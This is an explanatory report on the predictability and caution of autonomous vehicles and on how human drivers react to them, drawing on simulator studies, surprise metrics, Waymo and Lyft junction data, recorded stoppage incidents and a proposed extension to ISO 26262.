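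In one simulation, the simulated driver was following another car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a time gap of 1.5 seconds when it braked hard. She took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to build up enough surprise to respond, and 0.2 seconds to move her foot between the pedals. The total was 1.4 seconds, just under the time gap. Across many simulations, the average response time stayed at about one second for gaps from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, so following more closely within that range doesn't seem to make the response faster. Nobody has tested this on people at the shortest gaps. If it holds for them, a driver who relies on braking alone can't safely follow much less than one second behind a car that may brake as hard as their own.

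Drivers also take longer to respond when someone breaks a rule, because they expect others to follow it. Schumann and colleagues built this expectation into a computer model of a driver and compared the model with people in a Canadian driving-simulator experiment. The participants had a green light, and another car turned right on red into their lane without giving way. When the car did this without slowing down, both the participants and the model often crashed. When the researchers removed the model's expectation that others will give way, it reacted sooner and avoided nearly every crash.

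Without the expectation that others would behave as usual, the simulated driver was unrealistically timid in ordinary traffic, because it had to prepare for anything other cars could physically do. Drivers get through a city at a reasonable speed by relying on this expectation, but they react more slowly when someone violates it. They would presumably be just as slow to react to an autonomous vehicle that ignored a local custom, though Schumann and colleagues included only a few basic rules, such as staying in lane and giving way.

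Drivers take longest to react when they can tell that something is wrong but not what will happen next. In a University of Leeds simulator study, which Schumann and colleagues also used, an oncoming car suddenly steered towards the participant's lane. The study tested three versions of this event, all with the same time before a collision, and people took about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to brake or steer. Most avoided a crash when the car crossed steeply in front of them or entered only part of their lane, but most crashed when it came straight at them and could either have continued or turned back.

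The Leeds researchers attribute those crashes to uncertainty about where the car was going, and the model supports this explanation. A simulated driver that predicted a single path for the oncoming car avoided every crash, though partly by luck, because swerving early could have caused a crash if the car had returned to its lane. The study had only 21 or 22 people per version, and an oncoming car in one's own lane is an extreme case. Still, it suggests that a vehicle whose next move remains unclear can delay other drivers' reactions by several seconds, far more than the 0.75-second difference Green reports between reactions to expected and surprising events.

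### Drivers who are looking away

All of these times assume the driver has a chance to see what is happening. Drivers often look at mirrors, signs, passengers and phones, and an autonomous vehicle can't choose to stop only when the driver behind is watching. It may also have to stop in its lane after a fault if it can't reach the side of the road.

*Analyzing Rear-End Collision Risk Relevant to Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), published by the American Society of Civil Engineers, models a human driver following an autonomous vehicle that stops in its lane. How she brakes depends on what she intends to do, what she expects from what she sees, and the limits of human control. The researchers then add distraction using a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of glance off the road and following distance, such as a glance of more than a second at a time gap of less than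 1.2 seconds.

Glancing away from the road matters most when the gap is short. Suppose the driver in the two-car example looks away for 0.8 seconds just as the car ahead begins to brake at 6 m/s², and needs another 0.75 seconds to react after she looks back. Her total delay is 1.55 seconds, so with a time gap of 1.2 seconds she hits the car at about 27 km/h. With a time gap of three seconds, she stops with 20 metres to spare.

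The combinations of following gaps and glances matter because drivers may look away more or less often depending on how close they are to the car ahead. Say that drivers follow at under 1.2 seconds for 10% of the time and look away for 5% of the time. A model that draws gaps and glances separately treats them as unrelated, so it would predict that both happen together 0.5% of the time. The true figure is lower if drivers keep their eyes on the road when they are close, and higher if those who follow closely are also the ones who use their phones.

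A vehicle that is predictable to an attentive driver may therefore still brake too abruptly for a following driver who has glanced away. More warning helps her only if it lasts longer than her glance, which is another reason why early, gentle braking is better than a clear signal at the last moment. Drivers seem to cope with Waymo's cars fairly well. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that other vehicles hit driverless Waymo cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars.

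### Putting a number on surprise

Reaction times show how much a wrong expectation can slow a driver's response, but designers also want to know how often a vehicle causes one. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, by Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), proposes a way to calculate this. The Waymo researchers trained a model on real traffic to predict how likely a vehicle was to be in each possible position at each moment over the next few seconds. They then compared these predictions with what the vehicle did.

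The simplest measure is surprisal, −log P(x), where P(x) is the probability that the observer gave to what happened. The less likely the event, the higher its score. But even the most likely event gets a score above zero, although people aren't surprised by what they most expected. The researchers therefore proposed residual information, which compares what happened with the most likely outcome:

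residual information = log (P of the most likely outcome ÷ P of what happened)

In this example, a driver considers three things the car ahead could do next. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| What the car ahead does | Probability on a clear road | Residual information | Probability before a red light | Residual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 2.8 |
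| Slows gently | 0.08 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Brakes hard | 0.02 | 3.8 | 0.15 | 1.7 |

The same hard braking is more than twice as surprising on a clear road as before a red light. Gentle slowing on a clear road also gets a high surprise score, although it is harmless to a driver following at a normal distance. A surprise score can't replace the two-car calculation because it doesn't account for distance or time to react.

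Surprise can also measure how much a movement changes someone's mind. Bayesian surprise does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each possible outcome, one takes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and then averages these values using the new probabilities as weights. Suppose the driver in the side road is 80% sure that the vehicle near the van is letting her out, and then sees it speed up and becomes 90% sure that it isn't. The divergence is

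0.9 × log (0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × log (0.1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 1.15

If the vehicle kept slowing instead and she became 98% sure that it was letting her out, the divergence would be only 0.15, but that is still above zero even though nothing surprising had happened. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues designed another measure, antithesis, that counts only outcomes she did not expect before and now finds more likely. Antithesis is 1.35 when the vehicle speeds up and zero when it keeps slowing.

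The researchers applied the measures to two events recorded by Waymo's cars. In one, a human driver cut in suddenly, and in the other, a human driver stopped abruptly during a right turn. The measures peaked at about the expected moments. This proof of concept used two hand-picked events and doesn't establish that the scores match what the drivers involved felt.

A more serious problem is that an erratic vehicle can get a low surprise score, because nobody is sure what it will do. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues consider this desirable, since people are less surprised when they had no firm expectation. But if the score is used to measure predictability, an erratic vehicle could be rated as predictable.

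Residual information can fail to show that the steady car in the merging model is more predictable than the hesitant one. Three seconds ahead, an observer's uncertainty about their positions had a standard deviation of about 1.5 metres for the steady car and 4.7 metres for the hesitant one. For a bell curve, residual information is the squared error divided by twice the variance, so if each car ends up three metres from where she expected it, the steady car scores 2.0 and the hesitant car only 0.2. But if her uncertainty is accurate, both cars score 0.5 on average. Their average surprisal still differs, at about 1.8 for the steady car and 3.0 for the hesitant one when positions are grouped into one-metre steps. Surprisal here is above zero even when a car ends up exactly where she expected it, which makes it awkward as a measure of surprise but useful for measuring predictability.

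### What Waymo's reference driver measures

In June 2026 Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a benchmark based on Schumann and colleagues' model. According to Waymo (2026), ReD simulates how a careful and competent human driver would respond to a dangerous situation, including whether she would brake, swerve or do both. The company uses it to assess how well its vehicles avoid crashes. An earlier benchmark, NIEON, covered only how soon an unimpaired driver with her eyes on the danger would react.

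ReD relies heavily on surprise, but only the surprise of a simulated driver who has to avoid someone else. If a car pulls out in front of a Waymo vehicle, ReD estimates what a good human driver would have done in the Waymo vehicle's place. It doesn't measure how much the Waymo vehicle surprises the people around it. A vehicle could avoid every crash that the reference driver avoids and still brake for reasons that nobody behind it can guess.

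The model could also simulate a driver following the autonomous vehicle. Waymo mentions interactions between road users as a possible extension, and Dinparastdjadid and colleagues had already suggested using surprise to check that autonomous vehicles drive predictably. The reference driver is careful and competent, though, and such a test would need a driver who follows too closely or looks at her phone, since that is the person most likely to hit a braking vehicle.

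### Likeness to human driving as a measure

Most other proposed measures compare the vehicle with recorded human driving. They include the distance from human paths and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the vehicle makes each choice and how often people do. Forecast error measures how far the vehicle ends up from where a prediction model expected it to be.

None of these necessarily measures whether a nearby driver can anticipate what the vehicle will do. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle three metres to the left and half pass it three metres to the right, the path with the smallest average squared distance from theirs goes straight into the obstacle, which no driver would expect.

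Comparing choices avoids this mistake but can give the best score to an unpredictable vehicle. Suppose human drivers give way half of the time at a narrow passage. An autonomous vehicle that also gives way half of the time, with no visible reason for its choice, has a divergence of zero, the best possible score, but the oncoming driver can predict its choice no better than chance. A vehicle that always gives way has a divergence of 0.69 and looks less human, but anyone who has met it a few times knows what it will do.

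Forecast error measures predictability more directly, but it depends on the forecaster as much as on the vehicle. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) modelled lane changes in which drivers show their intentions and test those of others. Compared with a version without this communication, the model reduced prediction error by up to 20% for lane changes that drivers had to make. The recorded driving was the same, so the improvement came from the model. Likewise, a computer that knows the exact speed of every car may forecast an autonomous vehicle well when a person driving behind it can't.

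### The proposal to extend ISO 26262

In June 2026, Shinde and colleagues proposed a change meant to address several of these problems. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for hazards that arise from faults, rates a hazard partly by its controllability, the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. That rating makes no sense for a vehicle without a driver, and the researchers want to supplement it with the vehicle's ability to bring itself to safety and its predictability to others.

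They divide predictability into four measures:

- conformity: how usual the movement is for that kind of situation, compared with a stated reference
- clarity of intent: how sure an observer can be about the vehicle's goal
- consistency of signals: whether indicators and brake lights agree with the movement, and how far in advance they come on
- unexplained abruptness: how often the vehicle brakes, swerves or hesitates sharply without an acceptable reason.

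The lowest-scoring measure determines the overall class, which ranges from P0 (best) to P3 (worst). A vehicle that is unpredictable only in certain conditions gets P2. A P2 rating worsens the vehicle's controllability class by one step, and a P3 rating worsens it by two. Shinde and colleagues call this way of combining the ratings illustrative.

They also turn the deadline in their definition of predictability into a formula:

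time when the true intent becomes clear ≤ time of the other driver's decision − her response time

Suppose the driver in the side road will decide to pull out three seconds from now, and needs one second to respond to what she sees. The vehicle near the van then has two seconds to make clear that it isn't letting her out. If it speeds up after two and a half seconds, it is too late, even though she hasn't moved yet. Her expectation may also take time to change. If it depends on the vehicle's last four seconds of movement, as in the merging model, the vehicle may have to start speeding up as much as five seconds before she decides.

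The proposal's score for clarity of intent is less convincing on its own. It runs from 0, when the observer considers all goals equally likely, to 1, when she is certain of one. If there are three possible goals and she gives one a 90% chance, the score is 0.64, whether or not she is right. At the parked van, all three drivers could be confident and wrong, and the vehicle would still score well. The deadline avoids this problem because it is judged against the vehicle's true intent, which testers know afterwards.

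The measure of abruptness has a similar gap. Shinde and colleagues don't count sharp braking against a vehicle if it had an acceptable reason, such as a hidden pedestrian. This is fair, since the vehicle should certainly brake. But the driver behind can't see the pedestrian either, so the score leaves out the braking she is least prepared for.

Shinde and colleagues treat a departure from recorded human driving as something to explain, not as proof of danger. They also warn against using the same measure to train a vehicle and to judge it. A planner rewarded for clear intent may raise its score by committing early to a movement it can't easily abandon, without helping the people around it. The researchers therefore want an independent check of what the vehicle does on the road.

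### Is there an official threshold?

According to Shinde and colleagues, none of the standards they review sets a number for how predictable an autonomous vehicle must be to other drivers. These standards include UL 4600, which covers the safety case a manufacturer has to make, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough. IEEE 2846 addresses a related subject, what an automated vehicle may reasonably assume about other people's behaviour, but not what they may assume about the vehicle.

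Engström and colleagues point to a related benchmark in the United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems, which includes a model of human performance for judging whether such a system avoids collisions. Like ReD, this benchmark concerns how the vehicle responds to others.

Shinde and colleagues propose no universal number either. They argue that the limits must differ between, for example, a truck entering roadworks and a robotaxi at a pedestrian crossing, because the observers, the cues they can see and the time they need all differ. That is reasonable, but it leaves each company to choose its own limits, reference for normal driving and model of the observer, and with enough freedom over these choices, almost any vehicle could pass.

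Road engineers have found a workable answer to much the same problem. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* explains that a road should let a driver see far enough ahead to stop before a stationary object. Engineers calculate this distance by adding together how far the car travels while she reacts and how far it travels while she brakes. They need to know how long nearly all drivers take to react, but not what each driver expects. A limit for autonomous vehicles could similarly set a minimum time between when a vehicle's movement becomes clear and when another driver has to act on it. The two-car example suggests at least 1.5 seconds for an attentive driver caught by surprise, and more if the limit is also meant to protect a driver who has just looked away.

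## Do autonomous vehicles drive more cautiously than people?

Autonomous vehicles have mostly driven more cautiously than people where researchers have measured it, but some companies' cars were far more cautious than others. At American junctions with a stop sign on every approach, Lyft's test cars left a gap about 2.5 seconds longer than human drivers did after another car had gone first, and Waymo's left one about a second longer. The recordings behind these figures are several years old, and Waymo's cars, which The Wall Street Journal says were once known for "achingly cautious behavior", have since become more assertive.

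### Why driving policies become cautious

A planner has to weigh a small chance of a crash against a delay that is certain. Suppose engineers count a collision as equal to a million seconds of delay, and waiting for the next gap takes five seconds. The vehicle should then pull out only if the probability of a collision is below five in a million. Even at that risk, a car that merged 20 times a day would crash about once every 27 years, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would have a crash about every ten days.

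With a threshold this low, the prediction software has to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in 100,000, although its training data contain few crashes. If it overestimates the risk of entering an ordinary gap in traffic, the vehicle waits, and nothing happens that would reveal the mistake.

Some designs don't estimate probabilities and instead plan for the worst that other drivers might do. Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, calculated how much room this takes when an autonomous vehicle joins a freeway. The vehicle has to stay safe even if the car ahead brakes to a stop while the driver behind is speeding up. If all three cars start at the same speed v, the gap it needs is

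gap = v·r + [v·ρ + ½aρ² + ((v + aρ)² − v²) ÷ 2b] + vehicle length

The first term is the room the autonomous vehicle needs in front, where r is its reaction time of 0.83 seconds. The bracketed expression is the room it needs behind, which is the distance the other driver covers before she brakes plus the extra distance she needs to stop because she has sped up. Her reaction time ρ is 2.5 seconds, her acceleration a is 3 m/s², and every car brakes at b = 4 m/s².

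In recordings of morning traffic on the US-101 freeway, human drivers merged into gaps that averaged between 27 and 43 metres, depending on traffic speed. Shetty and colleagues found that a vehicle planning for the worst case would have needed 76 to 94 metres.

The table applies the formula at 41 km/h, the average speed in one of the recorded periods, when drivers used gaps of about 36 metres. (The researchers' own figures are a few metres higher, presumably because the recorded cars weren't all going at the same speed.)

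| What the driver behind does before she reacts | Gap needed if she reacts after 2.5 s | Gap needed if she reacts after 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | 80 m | 49 m |
| Holds her speed | 42 m | 30 m |

The gap that people used counts as safe under only the mildest of these four assumptions. The worst case assumes that the driver behind speeds up by 27 km/h without noticing that a car is moving into her lane. Dropping that assumption nearly halves the required gap.

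Shetty and colleagues also considered a vehicle turning left across oncoming traffic when a queue of cars hides the lane it has to cross. Even with oncoming drivers who react in 0.7 seconds, the vehicle can guarantee safety only if the hidden cars are travelling at 27 km/h or less. On most roads, a vehicle that turned only when safety was guaranteed would have to wait until the queue had gone.

The researchers conclude that worst-case planning isn't practical, and that vehicles should exchange information by radio with each other and with roadside equipment. The second conclusion is harder to accept, because people merge into these gaps every day without radio links, though they sometimes crash.

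### The freezing robot problem

An overly cautious planner may leave a robot unable to move. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the "freezing robot" problem. Once the robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe.

Suppose an autonomous vehicle on a slip road needs six seconds to join a lane where the cars are 36 metres apart, and its software forecasts each car separately. In Siebinga and colleagues' merging model, an observer's uncertainty about the acceleration of a car holding its speed had a standard deviation of 0.33 m/s². Over six seconds, that produces a standard deviation of 6 metres in the car's position. To cover 99.7% of the possibilities, the software has to allow 18 metres in each direction. The car ahead might be 18 metres further back than forecast and the car behind 18 metres further forward,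 which would close the 36-metre gap.

The next gap looks no better, because its forecast starts with the same uncertainty. When the slip road runs out, the vehicle has to stop, and it then needs an even larger gap. While the vehicle accelerates from a standstill to 41 km/h at 3 m/s², the car behind gets 22 metres closer. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) notes that worst-case planning can make a merge like this overly conservative or even infeasible, meaning that no plan satisfies the safety limits.

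More accurate forecasts help in light traffic, but they don't solve the problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis by Trautman (2013), showed that a robot can freeze even with exact forecasts of where each person is going. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no space for it, although they would move apart if it came towards them. Similarly, a forecast that a line of cars will stay ten metres apart may be correct as long as nobody tries to merge, but it doesn't account for a driver who would slow down if the vehicle indicated and moved towards her lane.

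Trautman tested several robot planners in 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that expected people to make room. Trautman's thesis describes a run in which the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. So a planner that gives people too much room can be less safe.

If a driver doesn't make room as expected, the result can be more dangerous for a car than for a robot moving at walking pace. But ignoring how other drivers might respond doesn't protect the car either. In the simulated merges of *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022), a strategy that ignored whether the driver on the main road would cooperate was the slowest to merge on average, and the merging car had to brake hard in every trial in which that driver didn't cooperate.

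It is not obvious when a sensible margin becomes excessive. *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022), by Mcity, a research centre at the University of Michigan, asks whether the shortest gap an autonomous vehicle accepts should be two seconds or five, and whether people would find it too timid if it waited for ten. One way to answer is to compare autonomous vehicles with the human drivers around them.

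### Waymo and Lyft at all-way stops

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares autonomous vehicles with human drivers, using two large sets of recordings from autonomous vehicles' sensors. Waymo's set contained about 570 hours of driving in six American cities, and Lyft's more than 1,000 hours in Palo Alto, California. The researchers selected junctions where every approach has a stop sign, so drivers have to settle among themselves who goes first. They found about 2,600 encounters between two vehicles whose paths crossed or merged. Roughly 970 involved an autonomous vehicle, and the rest involved only human drivers.

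The main measure was post-encroachment time, the number of seconds between the first vehicle leaving the point where the paths meet and the second arriving there. A longer time means the second driver left a larger margin.

| Average post-encroachment time (s) | Human goes after human | Autonomous vehicle goes after human | Human goes after autonomous vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, crossing | 4.1 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
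| Waymo, merging | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Lyft, crossing | 4.7 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Lyft, merging | 4.6 | 7.1 | 3.3 |

Waymo's cars left 19% more time than people when merging and 31% more when crossing. Lyft's left over 50% more in both cases. These differences equal 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations of the variation between individual encounters for Waymo, and 1.1 and 1.3 for Lyft. Lyft's cars may have been even more cautious, because the study counted only encounters with a post-encroachment time under ten seconds. Lyft's average was above seven seconds, so some longer waits were probably excluded.

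Lyft's cars also drove more slowly than people when they went second in crossing encounters, averaging 2.9 m/s compared with 3.5 m/s, and they pulled away from a standstill more gently. Waymo's cars averaged 3.2 m/s, compared with 3.4 m/s for people, and pulled away much as people did.

Other measures show a smaller difference. Rahmani and colleagues calculated how close, in seconds, the two vehicles in each encounter came to colliding, assuming both kept their speed and direction. The autonomous vehicles clearly kept a larger margin than people only in Lyft's merges, at 7.2 seconds compared with 6.1. Their caution therefore showed mainly in how long they waited after the other driver had gone.

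The researchers also calculated the hardest braking the second vehicle would have needed at any moment to stop before the paths met. This averaged 0.4 m/s² for Waymo's cars and 0.5 to 0.6 m/s² for people, and Lyft's cars needed about as much as people did. Rahmani and colleagues believe that human drivers pushed Lyft's cars into giving way more often than Waymo's. The braking figures alone are weak evidence for that, but the expected arrival times are better evidence. Human drivers who went ahead of a Lyft car had often been due to arrive after it. The pattern of expected arrival times for Lyft's cars clearly differed from that of human drivers in the same position, while the pattern for Waymo's cars didn't differ significantly.

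When human drivers went second, they left less time after an autonomous vehicle than after another human driver. They would also have needed to brake harder, though the required 0.7 to 0.9 m/s² is still gentle. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that people slowed down late because they weren't sure whether the autonomous vehicle was yielding. That is plausible, but the recordings don't show what the drivers were thinking.

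Human drivers also behaved more consistently around autonomous vehicles. In Waymo's merges, the standard deviation of people's post-encroachment times was 1.0 second when they went after a Waymo car, compared with 1.9 seconds after a human driver. In Waymo's crossings it hardly differed. The braking people needed was no more uniform around autonomous vehicles than around human drivers, and their acceleration varied more around Lyft's cars. Some of the consistency may have come from the autonomous vehicles themselves, because post-encroachment time depends on both vehicles, and Waymo's cars all follow much the same driving policy, whereas human drivers differ from one another. The researchers want more data before they conclude that autonomous vehicles make traffic more uniform.

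These numbers come from earlier cars than the robotaxis of 2026. Lyft's vehicles were test cars with safety drivers, and Lyft sold the division that ran them in 2021. Waymo first released its recordings in 2021, when its cars outside the Phoenix area also had safety drivers. The two companies also drove in different places. Human drivers in the Lyft recordings left more time than those in the Waymo recordings, so each company's cars are best compared with the human drivers around them.

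Rahmani and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Waymo's recordings by Hu and colleagues (2023), which also found that the autonomous vehicles kept much longer time gaps than human drivers when following other vehicles. They also took longer to respond to changes in traffic.

### Stops and hesitations on video

Averages like these can't show what an awkward encounter looked like to the people in it. *The Halting Problem* (Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen, 2023) closely examines such moments in 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, filmed by enthusiasts riding in Waymo cars and Teslas.

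The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car slowed, and both adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. The family reasonably took this to mean that they could cross, but the car moved off as they stepped out, and they had to jump back onto the pavement. A passenger shouted an apology from the window.

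The car behaved cautiously for the first 11 seconds. The danger came when it set off again, because its long stop had led the family to change their minds. A driver who drove past after the wave would have been less polite but much easier to understand.

Choi's *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* describes another case, in which a self-driving car had the right of way at an intersection but let five others go first. Brown's explanation is that the other drivers had slowed to let it through, but the software did not treat their slowing as an offer.

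The same hesitation can also keep two vehicles stuck. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes filming autonomous vehicles at four-way intersections in the United States. The vehicles stopped, took a very long time to decide whether to go, and sometimes set off at the same moment as another car, which made them stop again. Other drivers couldn't tell whether the vehicles were going.

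Hannah Pelikan, who works with Brown and films self-driving shuttle buses, argues that traffic has no "time-out mode". When a vehicle stops because its software is uncertain, other people on the road still have to respond to it. If people are making space for the vehicle, Pelikan says, it should take the opportunity quickly.

These videos show how hesitation can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, because people who film their rides are more likely to upload the strange moments and 18 hours is very little driving. Some of the 2023 footage shows Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a driver had to supervise, rather than an autonomous vehicle, and all of it shows software that is now at least three years old. Stockholm University's account suggests that the timing problem persists in newer software, though it gives no counts and doesn't include the date Brown filmed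 each encounter.

Specialists think the problem matters. In *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025) reviewed the research, interviewed experts and proposed a framework for building vehicles that behave predictably and meet other road users' social expectations. They then surveyed researchers, technicians, policymakers and other professionals around the world, whose answers supported the framework's importance. The survey collected opinions about what developers should work on and didn't measure how cautiously any vehicle drives. The people who answered it probably cared about the subject already.

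### Stopping as a fallback

When an autonomous vehicle's software can't find an acceptable plan, stopping is the obvious choice because a stationary car can't drive into anything. Brown (2024) writes in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that stopping in the road was the most common response to an unusual situation in the videos. Some of these situations were trivial, such as a driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop or a traffic cone slightly out of place, and a human driver could have resolved them with a glance or a gesture.

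A stopped car can still cause harm, for example by blocking a fire engine. Other drivers also have to steer around it, often without knowing whether it is about to move. Hackaday's *Why Do Self-Driving Cars Keep Causing Traffic Jams* (2023) reports that a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco stopped at a red light and later did not move for 13 minutes.

The disruption is worse when several vehicles stop together. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) quotes a social media post about six Cruise cars that stopped at a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes. According to the post, two were on the wrong side of the road, traffic came to a standstill, and people didn't know what to do. Cruise was already carrying paying passengers in the city without safety drivers.

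Human drivers differ in how much risk they accept, so they rarely all stop for the same reason. In fog, some slow down, a few pull over and most carry on. Cars that share one driving policy may all stop under the same conditions. Fog made several autonomous vehicles in San Francisco stop and block traffic, Brown told the University of Copenhagen, even though fog is extremely common there.

Programming vehicles to clear the road instead wouldn't always be safer. In October 2023, a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had hit first, and stopped. It then tried to pull over to avoid blocking traffic, and dragged the pedestrian about six metres. Staying where it was would have been much better. The right fallback depends on why the vehicle stopped and what is around it, and the software may have failed to work those things out.

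Stoppages have continued with newer fleets. Zhou's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (2025) reports that in December 2025 two Waymo cars touched lightly on a San Francisco street, stopped, and blocked a third. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that robotaxis were still disrupting emergency responses. By August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that its cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for. If the cars usually respond to unfamiliar situations by stopping, expanding into new cities will probably cause more stoppages until the software can handle those situations.

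## How do people drive when an autonomous vehicle is nearby?

Most people drive near an autonomous vehicle much as they would near any other car, but some follow it more closely or pull out into shorter gaps in front of it. In experiments the average change is usually small, often a fraction of a second or a couple of metres. People may be responding to how the vehicle moves, whether or not they know a computer is driving. Or they may recognise an autonomous vehicle and act on what they believe about such vehicles. A company can change how its cars move with a software update, but has much less control over what people believe about them.

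### Merging with a computer without knowing it

Scarì and colleagues tested the effect of a computer-driven car's movement alone by not telling participants that a computer was driving. Twenty participants, in ten pairs, drove in linked simulators with virtual-reality headsets that showed the road from the driver's seat and tracked their eyes. The researchers told them that they would meet only each other, but in half of each participant's 40 merges, the other car was driven by an interaction-aware controller, software that takes people's likely reactions into account when it plans.

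In each trial, one car was on a single-lane motorway and the other was on a slip road. Cruise control brought both to the start of the merging lane, where a sound signalled that the drivers had full control. On each road, each participant drove ten merges against a person and ten against the controller. Throughout, participants could press buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt.

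The controller did nearly as well as people by the usual measures. There were 3 crashes between people and 11 with the controller, which the researchers report as 1% and 3% of trials. This gap wasn't statistically significant, but 14 crashes are too few to rule out a real difference. The car already on the motorway usually stayed in front, whoever was driving the other car.

Participants spent significantly longer looking at the other car when the controller was driving it. They also felt safe less often at the end of the merge, mainly when they were joining from the slip road. Scarì and colleagues take the extra looking time as a sign of mental effort. That is plausible, but they measured total looking time, which would also rise if it took longer to settle which car went first.

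Afterwards, 13 of the 20 participants said that cars of different colours had behaved differently. The researchers had not mentioned that the controller's cars were green and grey and the participants' own were yellow and blue. One participant said a green car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another called the green and grey cars "aggressive, reckless". All 13 said they had adjusted their own driving, at least slightly. Five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to merge first, while seven became more cautious and kept their distance or let the other car go. People therefore reacted in opposite ways to the same confusing cars, which would make their driving harder for the cars' software to predict.

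Participants objected to indecision, abrupt changes of speed and attempts to get ahead rather than to timidity, so making a vehicle less cautious won't necessarily make it easier to predict.

The study tested only one controller, and the researchers had to retune it for their simulator, so a better-tuned version might have seemed less reckless. The simulated cars had no rear-view mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads, which was tiring in a headset. Most participants were students and researchers at Delft University of Technology who already knew something about autonomous vehicles. Participants had also practised ten merges with each other and none with the controller. The question about colours may have encouraged some to remember differences they had barely noticed.

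### Following a car that brakes at a constant rate

In *Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2020), Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues also kept the purpose of their experiment from participants. Forty-eight people aged 18 to 30 each followed a simulated car along a straight road with eight stop signs. For half the participants, the lead car represented an autonomous vehicle. It braked for each stop sign at a constant rate, which ranged from 1 to 3.25 m/s² across the signs, and pulled away gently at 0.5 m/s². For the other half, the lead car copied the recorded speeds of four experienced human drivers.

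People following the "autonomous" car braked less evenly than it did, slowing to about 8 km/h and then creeping up to the stop sign. Their overall braking differed significantly from the lead car's (p = 0.04), whereas people following the human-modelled car showed no such difference. But when the researchers tested the four braking rates separately, none showed a significant difference, so the evidence for a mismatch is weak. A clearer pattern is that people braked gradually when the lead car slowed at 1 m/s² and late when it braked harder.

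The most striking difference was in following distance, which averaged 24.6 metres behind the "autonomous" car and 46.1 metres behind the human-modelled one. Participants didn't know that the first car was supposed to be autonomous, so this is weak evidence that people follow autonomous vehicles more closely. A simpler explanation is that the human-modelled car outpaced them, since it sometimes exceeded the 48 km/h speed limit and sometimes accelerated at 3 m/s². The "autonomous" car pulled away so slowly that the participants behind it, who accelerated at about 1.25 m/s², soon caught up.

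The simulator was also basic, with one curved screen and no engine sound. The smallest recorded distance in each group was below zero, meaning at least one participant's car overlapped the car ahead. Some people may not have treated the distances as they would on a road.

### What the label changes

TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017) describes the reverse experiment, in which every simulated car followed the same program and the only difference was whether it was labelled as self-driving. TRL, a British transport research company, ran it as part of the GATEway project on driverless vehicles in Greenwich, London. Sixty drivers sat in a full-size car surrounded by screens. They first read that self-driving vehicles avoid risk and obey traffic law, and learned to recognise them by a sensor on the roof.

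In one task, participants waited at a give-way line to cross a stream of 20 cars travelling at 32 km/h, with gaps that grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. They accepted an average gap of 4.62 seconds when 20% of the cars carried sensors and 4.42 seconds when 80% did. The 0.2-second difference, less than two metres at that speed, was only just statistically significant.

It is also hard to attribute to the label. If participants had trusted the cars with sensors to brake for them, they should have accepted shorter gaps in front of those cars than in front of ordinary ones. TRL found no significant difference, although the study may have been too small to detect one.

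In the other task, participants could overtake a slow car by pulling out in front of a vehicle approaching in the next lane, or wait for that vehicle to pass. They pulled out in only 45 of 360 drives. The rate was 15% when the approaching vehicle had a sensor and 7.5% when it didn't, but TRL had too few cases to test the difference statistically, and four people accounted for almost half of them.

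One of the four drivers pulled out in front of every car labelled as self-driving, but never in front of an ordinary one. He explained that the self-driving cars "dropped back when you pull out". The ordinary cars would also have dropped back if he had pulled out in front of them.

Most participants said they had judged the gap and the other car's speed as usual, and some hadn't noticed whether the car was self-driving until it had passed. A few tried to take advantage of cars labelled as self-driving. A 29-year-old woman was "actively looking for self-driving vehicles" at the junction because she thought she could use a smaller gap in front of them. Others hadn't changed their driving but said they would pull out in front of a self-driving car if they were in a hurry. One woman trusted human drivers more than self-driving cars.

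The participants in the experiment were under no pressure to get anywhere and described themselves as careful and patient drivers. They had read about autonomous vehicles only minutes earlier. Impatient drivers who meet robotaxis every day might take more advantage of them.

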